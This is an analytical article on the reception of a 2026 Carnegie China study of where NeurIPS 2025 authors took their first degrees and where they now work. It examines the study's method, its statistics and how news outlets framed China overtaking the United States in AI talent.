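# How the 2026 Carnegie China study of AI talent was received in the debate over US–China competition

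## The Carnegie China study and its numbers

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* is a study of where leading AI researchers earned their first degrees and where they work now. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang wrote it at Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and published it on 23 September 2026. They found that 41% of the researchers in their sample worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%.

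Ma directs Carnegie China, an East Asia-based research centre with its office in Singapore, according to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (NCUSCR, 2026), the page for his October talk to the National Committee on United States–China Relations. His study came out the week Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. The News International reported it on 25 September in *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), alongside its coverage of the summit. By early October the same data had appeared under opposite headlines. The technology site The Next Web ran *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), while The Straits Times reprinted a New York Times article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

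The study is the third edition of a series that began at MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. All the editions draw on the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly machine learning conference that accepts only a minority of the papers submitted to it. MacroPolo (2019) tried the idea out on the papers of NeurIPS 2018 and credited Chinese-born researchers with about 9% of the most elite work there. For the first full Global AI Talent Tracker, as the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* recounts, Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee gathered the undergraduate college, graduate school and current employer of authors at NeurIPS 2019. They had 675 authors, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

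MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for NeurIPS 2022. The share of authors with a first degree from China had risen from 29% to 47% in three years, though more authors still worked in the United States than in any other country. About 42% of researchers worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019, so the tendency to stay at home was visible well before the 2026 study. The press had already declared a Chinese lead in March 2024, when WRAL TechWire ran *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, another New York Times reprint, which quoted Ma as MacroPolo's managing director. That lead was in first degrees, and China did not lead on workplace as well until the 2025 data.

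MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took the series over.

### How the count works

Ma and Yang started with the 5,823 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, which had 25,677 authors. They call these authors elite, "the 'Navy Seals' of the field", a description that other researchers dispute. They took career histories from OpenReview, NeurIPS's submission platform, where researchers enter their own education and employment. Stan reports that AI coding tools helped process the records and people checked the results. Ma and Yang kept the 10,280 authors (40%) whose path they could follow from first degree to present employer.

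Each of the 10,280 researchers was then labeled with a country of origin, meaning the country of their first degree, and the country where they work. Every result in the study comes from cross-tabulating these two labels. A country's work share is the percentage of the sample that works there. Its retention rate is the percentage of researchers originating there who also work there. Its net gain or loss is the number of researchers working there minus the number who originated there.

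The study assigns origin by the country of a researcher's first degree, which Sheehan and Zhuang call only a "rough proxy" for nationality. Kaiming He, lead author of one of the most cited papers of the century, went to Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so he would count as a Chinese-origin researcher in the United States. Fei-Fei Li would count as US-origin because she took her first degree at Princeton, although she grew up in Sichuan. Both scientists appear in a summary of a Washington Post article by Ma that the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) published as *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*.

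The second label also has a problem, because many authors at a machine learning conference are doctoral students. The study's takeaways describe people as "working" in a country without distinguishing students from employees. In the 2019 pilot, MacroPolo used authors' current affiliations to place them where they "study or work today", so a doctoral student at Tsinghua counted for China. That practice seems to have continued, since nine of the top ten institutions in the new ranking are universities, and professors and postdoctoral researchers alone could hardly account for that. If so, some of the 41% have not yet entered the job market, and a Chinese graduate who begins a doctorate in China already counts as retained.

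Counting people with two employers affects the national totals less than the ranking of institutions. One researcher, for example, holds posts at both MIT and Google DeepMind, and which affiliation is counted would move MIT or Google in that ranking. It would change a country's share only if the two employers were in different countries.

The 2025 sample is much larger than the 2022 one. The 2022 figures include 1,460 researchers of Chinese origin, 46.3% of the total, which implies a sample of about 3,150. In a random sample of that size, a share of 27% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, and for 2025 the margin is about one point. The share of researchers working in China rose by more than 13 percentage points, so chance explains little of the change.

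Selection is a more serious concern. Ma and Yang write that they followed the method of earlier editions, except that the previous one used a much smaller random sample. The 2025 sample consists of people with complete records, who may differ from the rest. China leads by 660 researchers in a sample of 10,280. Another 15,397 authors are outside the sample, and if the United States led among them by a little over four percentage points, the two countries would be tied across the whole conference. To restore its 2022 lead, the United States would have to be ahead by more than 36 points among those authors, which is very hard to believe. The evidence for a shift towards China is therefore much stronger than the evidence for which country was ahead in 2025.

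The Economist did its own analysis of NeurIPS authors and found that 51% of those at the 2025 conference had started out in China, according to 凤凰网; City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives the figure as half. Carnegie China's figure is 57%. The gap does not prove that either count is wrong, since The Economist may have used a different sample or a different definition of starting out in China, but it is large enough to matter. If 51% is right for the conference as a whole, and people of Chinese and non-Chinese origin choose workplaces in the proportions Ma and Yang found, China and the United States would each have about 36% of the authors.

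### The results for 2022 and 2025

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gave the work shares to one decimal place on the day of publication. Most of the other figures below come from the study's charts, as reported by the South Korean daily 헤럴드경제 in *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). A dash means that the study's takeaways give only the 2025 value for that measure.

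| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work share, United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work share, China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Origin, China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Origin, United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Retention rate, China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Retention rate, United States | — | 88.7% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Net gain, United States | — | +2,145 |
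| Net loss, China | — | −1,729 |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |
| Top institution | Google | Peking University |

In the 2025 sample, 5,903 people took their first degree in China. Of these, 1,847 work elsewhere and 4,056 stayed. Another 118 people came from other countries, bringing the number working in China to 4,174. Far fewer people, 1,369, took their first degree in the United States, and 155 of them left, but 2,300 came from other countries, bringing the number working there to 3,514.

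Subtracting departures from arrivals gives the American gain of 2,145 and the Chinese loss of 1,729. These figures compare where people started with where they are now, however long ago they moved. Neither measures migration in a single year, although the phrase "net gain in 2025" can be read that way. A researcher who left Beijing for California in 2005 and published at NeurIPS in 2025 is one of the 1,847.

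The raw totals also cannot be compared with those from 2022, because the later sample is about three times as large, but percentages of the sample can be. The share of the sample working in the United States exceeded the share originating there by 26.6 percentage points in 2022 and by 20.9 in 2025. The share working in China fell short of the share originating there by 19.2 points in 2022 and by 16.8 in 2025. By this measure, the American surplus and the Chinese deficit both shrank but remain large.

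The ratio in the second-to-last row is prominent in the study but needs careful reading, because it depends on a small number of US-origin researchers in China. In 2025 about 1,250 researchers of Chinese origin worked in the United States, so a ratio of 30 to 1 implies that only about 42 researchers of US origin worked in China. For 2022 the same arithmetic gives about 464 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and ten US-origin researchers in China. If the 2022 sample had included eight US-origin researchers in China instead of ten, the ratio would have been 58 to 1, and with twelve it would have been 39 to 1. The movement is clearly overwhelmingly from China to the United States, but much of the fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 could be due to chance.

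The ranking of institutions changed as much as the national shares did. 헤럴드경제 explains that the list goes by the institutions to which authors belong, and Google's first place in 2022 makes sense only on that reading. Ma and Yang describe KAIST, a South Korean technical university, as third in "producing" top talent, which could be mistaken for a ranking of where people trained. In 2022 the top ten were Google, Tsinghua, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft, Meta, Peking University, Berkeley and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In 2025 they were Peking, Tsinghua, KAIST, Shanghai Jiao Tong, MIT, Stanford, Google, the University of Science and Technology of China, Zhejiang University and Illinois. The number of Chinese universities in the top ten rose from two to five, while the number of companies fell from three to one.

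### A small mismatch with MacroPolo's figures

The Carnegie China study's 2022 figures differ somewhat from those MacroPolo published at the time. MacroPolo put the Chinese share of origin at 47%, compared with 46.3% in the study. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, MacroPolo's figures were 18% for the United States and 2% for South Korea. The study has 19.8% and 4.8%.

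Rounding explains all or nearly all of the Chinese discrepancy. It cannot explain the Korean one, and chance could explain that only if MacroPolo had sampled no more than a few hundred people. Ma and Yang more probably recalculated the 2022 figures from different or corrected records, or used a different rule to assign some people to countries. Their takeaways do not mention the discrepancies.

The choice of baseline changes little for the two largest countries. China's share by origin rose by ten or eleven points, depending on the baseline, and the American share fell by five or six and a half. The choice matters more for South Korea, which produced 5.7% of the sample in 2025. That is nearly three times MacroPolo's baseline figure but less than a point above Carnegie China's. These comparisons cover only shares by origin. The choice of baseline could have a larger or smaller effect on the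 shares by place of work, which the headlines were based on.

### How Ma and Yang read their results

Ma and Yang divide AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, five layers they take from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. They write that American laboratories release the most capable models and that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, follow close behind. In their view, elite researchers drive that contest, which makes the model layer "essentially a proxy competition for talent". They assume this without testing it.

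The study's subtitle says that the United States and China together "are extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent", not that China has overtaken the United States. This is correct for the two countries combined. The share of top AI talent working in either country rose from 73.5% to 74.8%, and the share originally from either country rose from 66.1% to 70.7%.

The American lead over Europe narrowed because the share of researchers working in the United States fell by 12 points while Europe, according to the study, became slightly more attractive as a place to work. The American lead as a source of researchers also shrank, from 12.6 points in 2022 to 6.9 in 2025. China therefore accounted for all of the combined US–Chinese gain.

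The takeaways are more balanced. Ma and Yang credit China with a "commanding lead" as a source of talent and call the United States a magnet for foreign researchers, especially Chinese ones. The share of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points, even though the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States fell from 31.8% to 21.2%. The sample included many more researchers of Chinese origin than before, so a smaller fraction of them could still make up a larger part of the US total.

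Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers are staying at home. China's AI industry has more jobs for graduates, and tighter American visa rules have made it harder for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering to come to the United States. Ma and Yang present no data that would separate the effects of the two.

South Korea keeps 77% of the researchers it produces, second only to the United States, and KAIST climbed twelve places in the ranking of leading institutions. In Singapore, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Europe keeps 60% of its researchers, and both ETH Zurich and Oxford fell out of the ranking. The share of researchers who come from India fell from 6.2% to 4%, and a smaller proportion of Indian researchers now work in the United States.

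According to 凤凰网's summary of his November article in the Washington Post, Ma urged the United States to revoke the proclamation from Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students. He argued that rapid American progress at the frontier of AI has depended heavily on talent from China.

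## Coverage that said China had overtaken the United States

Most early reports on the study said that China had overtaken the United States, and the study's figures support this well. In 2022 the share of researchers working in the United States was 19 percentage points higher than the share working in China. By 2025 China's share was six points higher, a swing of almost 26 points. China was also the largest source of researchers, with more than four times the American share, and it was keeping more of them.

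China reached first place because a larger share of the sample had started out there and a larger share of those people had stayed, and it needed both changes. In 2022, 46.3% of the sample had started out in China and 56.6% of those had stayed, which comes to 26% of the sample. In 2025 the figures were 57.4% and 68.7%, which comes to 39%. Arrivals from elsewhere added about one point to China's work share in each year. If retention had stayed at its 2022 level, China's work share in 2025 would have been just under 34%, slightly below the American share. If retention had risen but the share starting out in China had not, the work share would have been about 33%.

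헤럴드경제 also pointed out that the United States had eight of the top ten institutions in 2022 but only four in 2025.

Supporters of this reading could add that China's position is less vulnerable to other governments' decisions. Of the researchers working in China in 2025, 97% had taken their first degree there, whereas 65% of those working in the United States had come from another country. A change in US visa policy could shrink the American total, while China's total hardly depends on foreigners. China's total could still fall if more Chinese graduates chose to leave.

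These figures cover only the authors at one conference. A reader can accept all of them and still doubt that China leads in AI, and reporters differed in how carefully they separated the figures from that broader claim. The work shares, which show the reversal, are the first of four figures that Ma and Yang display above their takeaways, but none of the six takeaways repeats them. Reporters who led with "overtaken" took their story from the displayed figures.

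### Earlier claims of a Chinese lead

The claim was circulating well before the study. In December 2025 Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), writing for the site AI World, analysed all papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025. They concluded that China had "overtaken all other regions" as the largest contributor and was still growing faster than any of them. Because they analysed papers, they could not show where the researchers had started out or how many had moved.

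Around June 2026, City AM, a London business paper, reported that China was overtaking the United Kingdom. Its main evidence was The Economist's analysis of where NeurIPS authors had started out, a measure of origin. It also cited the research-data company Digital Science, which found more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe combined. That lead is much bigger than the one Ma and Yang found three months later, but it covers a much broader population.

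By July the claim about workplaces had spread on the Chinese internet. In *全球AI人才数据图引发热议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, Xi Chunying described two widely shared charts. In the first, which was labelled as based on the employers of NeurIPS first authors, China had passed the United States by 2025 as the main workplace of top AI researchers. The second gave MacroPolo's older finding that 47% of top researchers had a Chinese first degree. Many users concluded from the charts that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI in every area.

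Xi accepted the trend but rejected the conclusion, arguing that first authors at one conference are only some of a country's researchers, and that researchers are only part of its strength in AI. He also warned that not all of the 47% had stayed in China to work. The first chart covered a narrower group than the Carnegie China study, which includes authors in any position on a paper. But Chinese readers were already familiar with the claim in the late September headline and the main objection to it.

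Other summer coverage credited China with exceptional researchers but still placed its developers behind their American rivals. In August, Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) profiled the computer scientists Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, once teacher and pupil. Its summary described scientists from a university laboratory using "ingenuity and imitation to chase down Anthropic and OpenAI".

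### From 23 to 28 September

The Information, an American technology news site, reported the study on the day it came out. Its headline said that China led the United States "in Top AI Talent", but didn't specify that the lead was by place of work. The opening was more exact, attributing the change to Chinese researchers who had "increasingly opted to stay" and giving the shares by place of work for both years. Retention explains only about half of the change, and China's growing share of first degrees contributed slightly more.

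The News International, a Pakistani daily, covered the study two days later. Pareesa Afreen's article opened with "Silicon Valley's pull on China's top AI minds is fading fast," which went further than her headline, which was only about workplaces. The study found that the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell by a third, which supports her claim, but she did not use this result. The one figure she gave on the American pull suggests the opposite. She wrote that the number of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points "last year", but the figure is the increase in their share of the US-based group since 2022.

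Afreen also quoted Ma, who called China's AI industry "formidable" and its pay "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Her example was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot AI. Neither quotation appears in the study's introduction or takeaways, and Afreen does not mention an interview or credit another outlet. She writes the second author's name as Yang Binyi, surname first, while the study gives it as Binyi Yang. She may have drawn on an earlier story from a news organisation that keeps the Chinese order, but the evidence for this is weak.

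The story reached South Korea on 26 September, when the daily Herald Gyeongje (헤럴드경제) carried a Yonhap news agency dispatch from Beijing. The headline was that top AI talent had chosen China over the United States, with Korea in fourth place. Another daily, Segye Ilbo, used nearly the same headline that day.

South Korea ranks fourth by where researchers work. After China and the United States, the dispatch lists Europe with 706 researchers, South Korea with 487, the United Kingdom with 312 and Singapore with 271. Because Europe is a region, South Korea was third among countries unless almost 70% of the 706 worked in a single European country.

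Most of the researchers in the Korean total are originally from South Korea. The country produced 5.7% of the sample, or about 586 people, and kept 77% of them, or about 450. Only about 35 researchers in the total can therefore have come from elsewhere, while some 135 from South Korea worked abroad. This left South Korea with a net loss of about 100 researchers, which the dispatch does not mention.

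헤럴드경제 also ran the dispatch under a misleading subheading. It claimed that the United States had been first in absorbing the world's talent until China overtook it last year. The Yonhap reporter's own figures contradict this, since they show the United States as the largest net recipient of researchers and China as the largest net loser. China did overtake the United States in the number of researchers it has, but it is far from first in the number it absorbs from abroad.

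Dating the change to "last year" is also a guess, though a reasonable one. Ma and Yang compare 2022 with 2025 and have no figures for the years between. If both shares changed at a steady rate, they would have crossed in early 2025.

The same subheading follows the study's wording in describing KAIST's rise from 15th to third among institutions that "produce" AI talent, but the ranking is based on where authors work or study. Stan, in The Next Web, ranked KAIST third among researchers' workplaces, which describes the table more accurately than the study's own text does.

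*Carrera por la IA* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, was the shortest report and had the fewest caveats. In its headline, RT promised to expose China's "uncomfortable" advantage over the United States. It said China had passed the United States "for the first time" as the country where elite researchers prefer to work, and called the American lead in 2022 overwhelming. RT left out retention rates, the flow of researchers between countries, and the fact that the United States still attracts researchers.

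RT interpreted the shares of first degrees, 57.4% for China and 13.3% for the United States, as evidence that the United States was falling behind in training elite researchers. But first degrees are only part of that training. The figures leave out Yang Zhilin's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, for example, because they record only where researchers were undergraduates. A fair test of RT's claim would need data on the countries where researchers earned their doctorates.

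Stan's article of 28 September has two headlines. The one on the page is "More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US". The one that appears when someone shares the link on a social network is broader, "China overtakes the US in elite AI talent". The article's first sentence makes clear that the comparison is about where researchers work, but many people who saw only the link will have missed this.

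Stan gave more space to the rest of the world than most coverage did. She cited Europe's fall in the institutional ranking and its low retention rate as evidence that it had lost ground. Ma and Yang also hold that view, but she left out their finding that Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place to work. She reported that more Chinese researchers were staying at home but did not give China's retention rate, so readers could not compare it with Europe's.

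Stan also cited two recent developments from outside the study. The Trump administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners, and Chinese AI and chip companies were giving their engineers shares to retain them. Afreen had also mentioned restrictions, in force since 15 September, on people leaving China after breaking export controls. The proposed fee and the exit rules came too late to explain where researchers worked in 2025, but they may matter for the next edition of the study.

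### From a location to a preference

Several of these reports treated data on where researchers work as evidence of what they want. RT wrote that researchers "prefer" China, Korean headlines used the word "chose", and The Information called China the "top destination" for elite talent. The study has no data on preferences, and "destination" is an odd word here because nearly all the researchers working in China had already studied there.

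Some of those who stayed surely turned down an American offer. Others may never have had one, may have been unable to get a visa, or may have been in the middle of a doctorate. The study's data do not distinguish between these groups. The study said that jobs and visa rules were "likely" the reasons for higher retention, but Afreen and the Yonhap reporter both dropped the "likely" and presented them as the explanation.

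Some coverage also described the conference in grander terms than the study did. Stan called NeurIPS "the field's most selective conference", RT called it the most prestigious in the world, and Yonhap called it the most authoritative. Ma and Yang write that people with accepted papers are still considered elite even though the conference has grown, and they acknowledge that they studied only one conference. Afreen, whose opening was the boldest of the group, was more restrained here and called it one of the top gatherings in machine learning. The grander descriptions make the count look more like a census of the world's best researchers, which is what a headline about "top AI talent" assumes it is.

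### The claim returns in November

On 19 November, Phoenix (凤凰网) retold Ma's Washington Post article. The study was eight weeks old by then, and other newspapers had used it to report that China had difficulty recruiting foreigners, but Phoenix presented it as evidence of Chinese strength. In its headline, Phoenix cited the Post and reported that China accounts for 60% of the world's AI elite and that the strongest papers all come from China.

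The second half of that headline goes far beyond the evidence in the article. Phoenix supports it with a single paper on deep residual learning, which Kaiming He and his co-authors published while at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. It is the most cited paper of the century by Nature's count, but one paper cannot show where all the strongest papers come from, and this one came from an American company's laboratory.

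Phoenix also presented the study's figures in a way that favoured China. It reported that 41% of the top researchers work in China but omitted the American figure of 34%. The only American percentage nearby is 13%, the share who took their first degree in the United States. A hurried reader could easily compare 41% with 13% and conclude that China employs three times as many top researchers as the United States. The title shown with the link adds to the confusion by saying that nearly 60% took their first degree in China and 41% "stayed" to work there. The 41% is a share of the whole sample. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% stayed, as Phoenix correctly reports further down.

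Phoenix cited other evidence alongside the study, some of it useful. The Economist found that nine of the ten universities that produced the most NeurIPS authors in 2025 were Chinese. Tsinghua alone had trained 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the highest-placed American university. Digital Science counted 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Phoenix also pointed out that China awarded roughly 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. These figures make it hard to dismiss China's position as an accident of Ma and Yang's sample. But most of them concern how many people China trains, about which there was little dispute.

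Phoenix also cited a leaked list suggesting that half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China, and The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Phoenix took this as proof of how much American AI depends on Chinese talent. It equally shows that American companies can still hire that talent, and every such researcher raises the American work share and lowers the Chinese one. Phoenix came close to the other reading of the study but did not report the study's migration figures.

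### How the headline spread

Some newsrooms reported on the study independently of one another. RT and The Next Web both linked to it, and Yonhap's dispatch has so many exact counts that its reporter must have worked from the charts. Phoenix reached the study through The Washington Post and also cites an October report in Nature that used the retention figures. Only The News International shows signs of an unnamed intermediate source. Several newsrooms seem to have looked at the same page and picked out the same result, perhaps because a change of leader makes a simpler headline than a change in retention.

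The table sets out which results each report included.

| Result | The News International | 헤럴드경제 | RT en Español | Stan | 凤凰网 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work shares, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | China only |
| Work shares, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shares of origin, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | China only | Yes |
| China's retention rate | Yes | Yes | No | No figure | Yes |
| More Chinese-educated researchers among those in the US | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
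| Arrivals and departures | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 30-to-1 ratio | No | No | No | No | No |

Three of the five articles mentioned that the United States still attracts researchers, though none did so near the top. Afreen mentioned it in the seventh of her eight paragraphs. Stan put it about halfway down, under a heading about Chinese researchers staying at home. The Yonhap reporter left it until near the end but gave the fullest account, with the numbers of people entering and leaving each country. Unlike RT's report, these three articles gave anyone who finished them enough information to question the headline.

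All five left out the 30-to-1 ratio, even though Ma and Yang show it directly after the work shares. In October, The Straits Times and IANS, in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), built the opposite story around that ratio.

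## Coverage that said the United States still attracts more researchers

On 6 October, two weeks after the study came out, The New York Times used it in an article by Zeyi Yang about China's difficulty in attracting foreigners, despite a visa for scientists and research grants. The Straits Times reprinted the article under a headline saying that China "struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers". In India, the news agency IANS published a similar report on 12 October, and the Hindi daily Jagran did so on 22 November.

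### The case for this reading

Ma and Yang call the United States "a magnet for global AI talent". They count 2,300 researchers who came to the United States from other countries, almost 20 times as many as the 118 who came to China. About 1,250 of the 2,300 came from China, slightly more than the 1,214 researchers in the United States who took their first degree there.

China's lead in the number of researchers working there comes almost entirely from its own graduates. Researchers from other countries are a fairer test of whether China or the United States attracts more people. Of the roughly 3,000 in the sample, about 1,050 (35%) work in the United States and about 76 (2.5%) work in China.

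Chinese researchers who went to the United States have also tended to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Those years included the pandemic and much of the worsening in relations between the two countries. But the 100 had established themselves before then, so their choices are weak evidence of whether today's graduates would stay.

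The Carnegie China study's counts have a similar limit because they ignore when people moved. If only 118 researchers with foreign first degrees were working in China in 2025, then no more than 118 can have arrived in the previous few years and stayed. But most of the 2,300 in the United States could have come 10 or 20 years ago, so the American total doesn't set a minimum for recent arrivals. The study is therefore good evidence that China had recruited few foreigners by 2025, but weaker evidence that the United States was still attracting them at its old rate.

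Even the figure of 118 may overstate China's success, because it probably includes Chinese citizens who went abroad for college and came home. Newspaper readers are unlikely to think of them as foreign recruits.

However, the share of researchers with a first degree from outside China who were working in China rose from about 1.7% in 2022 to 2.7% in 2025. Chance alone would not easily produce a rise of that size, though the 2022 figure is based on only about 30 people. This rise and the falling proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States both favour China, but the United States still has a very large advantage in attracting people from abroad.

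### China's visa and grants

The visa, called the K visa, is for young people in science and technology. On 7 August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), adopted the decision that created it, and the decision took effect nationwide on 1 October. A government notice, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), promised holders better terms than the 12 existing types of ordinary visa on number of entries, period of validity and length of stay. Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* (2025) reported that the government was aiming at graduates of "renowned" universities in China or abroad, and that the change was the first major update to the visa system in several years.

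The study can show almost nothing about whether the K visa works. NeurIPS took submissions for its 2025 conference in May, nearly three months before the State Council adopted the decision. People who moved to China on the new visa would appear there in the sample only if they had submitted a paper first, moved in the autumn or later, and then updated their employment record. IANS concluded from the study that China's efforts had "yielded limited success so far", but it gave no figures for visas issued or applications received. It did warn that recent American visa restrictions and funding cuts might not show up in the data yet, and the same caution applies to the K visa.

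Later editions of the study may miss some of the visa's effect too. A Kenyan who takes a first degree at Tsinghua and stays on with a K visa would count as a Chinese-origin researcher whom China had retained. Visa holders would count as arrivals only if they had taken their first degree outside China.

The grants are easier to judge because they have a longer history. Teng (2026), in *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, reported for the news agency AFP that state programmes such as the Thousand Talents Plan, which dates from 2008, have offered overseas experts generous funding and fast-tracked hiring. These programmes had years to bring foreign AI researchers to China before the 2025 conference. If they had brought many who were still there and publishing at NeurIPS, the total would be well above 118.

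Teng's own story was more hopeful for China. Academics told AFP that the country was becoming a popular destination even for people the government had not targeted, especially those early in their careers. Mejed Jebali, a doctoral candidate in AI from Tunisia, spoke of "amazing advanced labs" and government money for AI. Such interviews cannot show how many people are coming, but they suggest that the newest arrivals are students, who may not publish at a leading conference for several years.

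In July, the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) also listed people ranging from a Nobel laureate to the creator of the first plant-identification app. The list covers all of science, and ten people in half a year is small compared with the totals in the Carnegie China study. Most of the people listed have Chinese names. Any who took their first degree in China before going abroad were returning, and the study has no separate category for returnees.

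This gap in the study matters because Chinese companies worked hard to bring Chinese researchers home. KrASIA found that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou were looking for returnees at NeurIPS, where several had booths. Sheehan told KrASIA that researchers once had to move to the United States to do the best AI research, but that by 2025 China offered many opportunities at the forefront. A doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 30% of the Chinese AI researchers around them went back. That is one person's impression of a younger group than the one Sheehan and Zhuang studied, but it is three times the return rate they found.

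The Carnegie China study does not distinguish researchers who returned to China from those who never left. Yang Zhilin, the returnee who founded Moonshot AI, would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China. He would raise China's retention rate and reduce its net loss, but he would not count as an arrival. China may therefore be recruiting from abroad with some success while attracting few foreigners. The Straits Times headline allowed for this by specifying foreign researchers. The evidence would not support a broader claim that China cannot recruit from abroad.

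### From The New York Times to IANS

IANS attributed its account to a report in The Star and did not claim to have read the study itself. It did not say which newspaper of that name it meant, but it was probably the Malaysian daily, which regularly reprints technology articles from The New York Times. The IANS dispatch also makes the same main claim as Zeyi Yang's article, mentions the same visas and grants, and uses the same 30-to-1 ratio. The Star was very probably carrying the New York Times article, although IANS named neither the Times nor Yang.

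If so, IANS was summarising a reprint of an article about the study. The IANS headline, that China "struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives", fits the data and is close to the one in The Straits Times, but several sentences in the body do not fit the data.

IANS wrote that Chinese researchers "continue to gravitate towards the United States", although more than three times as many were working in China as in the United States. It also reported, attributing the point to Ma, that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased. Chinese-origin researchers had become a larger share of all researchers based in the United States, but the proportion of Chinese researchers who go there had fallen. Most readers would take IANS's wording to mean that this second figure had risen. Ma may well have explained this correctly, and a later writer may have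 shortened the explanation.

IANS first mentioned China's improved retention in the seventh of the dispatch's 12 paragraphs, which said China had become "increasingly successful at retaining domestic talent". The next paragraph added that more researchers educated in China were building careers at home. Neither paragraph gave a figure. The headline and first six paragraphs were all about the talent China fails to attract and the talent the United States still attracts. IANS left out the shares of researchers working in each country, so readers could not learn from the dispatch that more of the researchers in the sample worked in China than in the United States.

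### How a count of people became a count of moves

The most serious error in the dispatch concerns the 30-to-1 ratio. IANS set 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2025 against a single one who "made the reverse move" to China. This compares people who were working in the United States with people who moved to China, and the word "reverse" implies that the 30 had just moved too.

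The ratio does not count moves. Its count for China includes only researchers of US origin, so it omits Chinese researchers going home, the people most likely to move from the United States to China. Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals over time and found that about one had returned to China for every nine who had stayed in the United States. Their group is small and was drawn from researchers with papers at an earlier conference, but the proportion is far higher than the one in 30 that IANS reported.

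The Carnegie Endowment also presents the ratio as a flow on its page for the study. The caption under the ratio is "Balance of talent flows", and Ma and Yang add that this is "still largely a one-way flow". The exact definition appears only beneath the figure for 2022, where they give 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China. A reporter who read only the large type could easily think the number described migration in 2025. IANS, or a writer whose work it used, made the mistake explicit by adding the word "move".

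The headline about foreign recruits is still accurate after the correction, because researchers of US origin are very rare in China. But the mistaken version greatly understates China's success in getting researchers back from the United States, the part of the competition in which China was gaining.

### India's place in the story

The full headline of *AI टैलेंट की जंग* ("The battle for AI talent") (Jagran, 2026) said that China's factory was making scientists while America skimmed off the cream, and asked where this left India. The article said that India trailed on almost every measure and had failed to keep its best AI researchers, who went to the United States.

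Jagran's figures are roughly right. It reported that about 60% of the researchers had studied for their first degree in China; the study's figure is 57%. It also reported that most of the 10,280 came from China or the United States, and 71% earned their first degrees in one of those countries. But it described the 10,280 as the researchers whose papers NeurIPS had accepted, when they are only a sample of those researchers.

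The study also supports the claim that India's place in the field is small and shrinking. India's share of first degrees had fallen to 4% by 2025, or about 410 people in the sample. No Indian institution appeared in the ranking of leading institutions in either year.

The evidence for a drain of talent to the United States is much weaker. Ma and Yang's takeaways give no retention rate for India, so they cannot show how many of its researchers leave. They report that "the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell", which could mean that a smaller proportion of Indian researchers worked there or that Indians made up less of the American total. Neither reading suggests that the drain was getting worse. If the first is correct, Indian researchers in the United States fell by more than a third as a proportion of the whole sample.

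A large share of India's best researchers may still work in America. Jagran gave the example of Anima Anandkumar, who studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and built her career at Caltech and the chip company Nvidia. Her career fits the article's argument, but India is also producing a smaller share of the world's NeurIPS authors than before. Keeping more graduates at home would not change that share, because the study counts people with a first degree from India as Indian wherever they work.

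The study treats every author in its sample alike, so its data also offer little support for calling America's researchers the "cream," which implies that those who left China were better than those who stayed.

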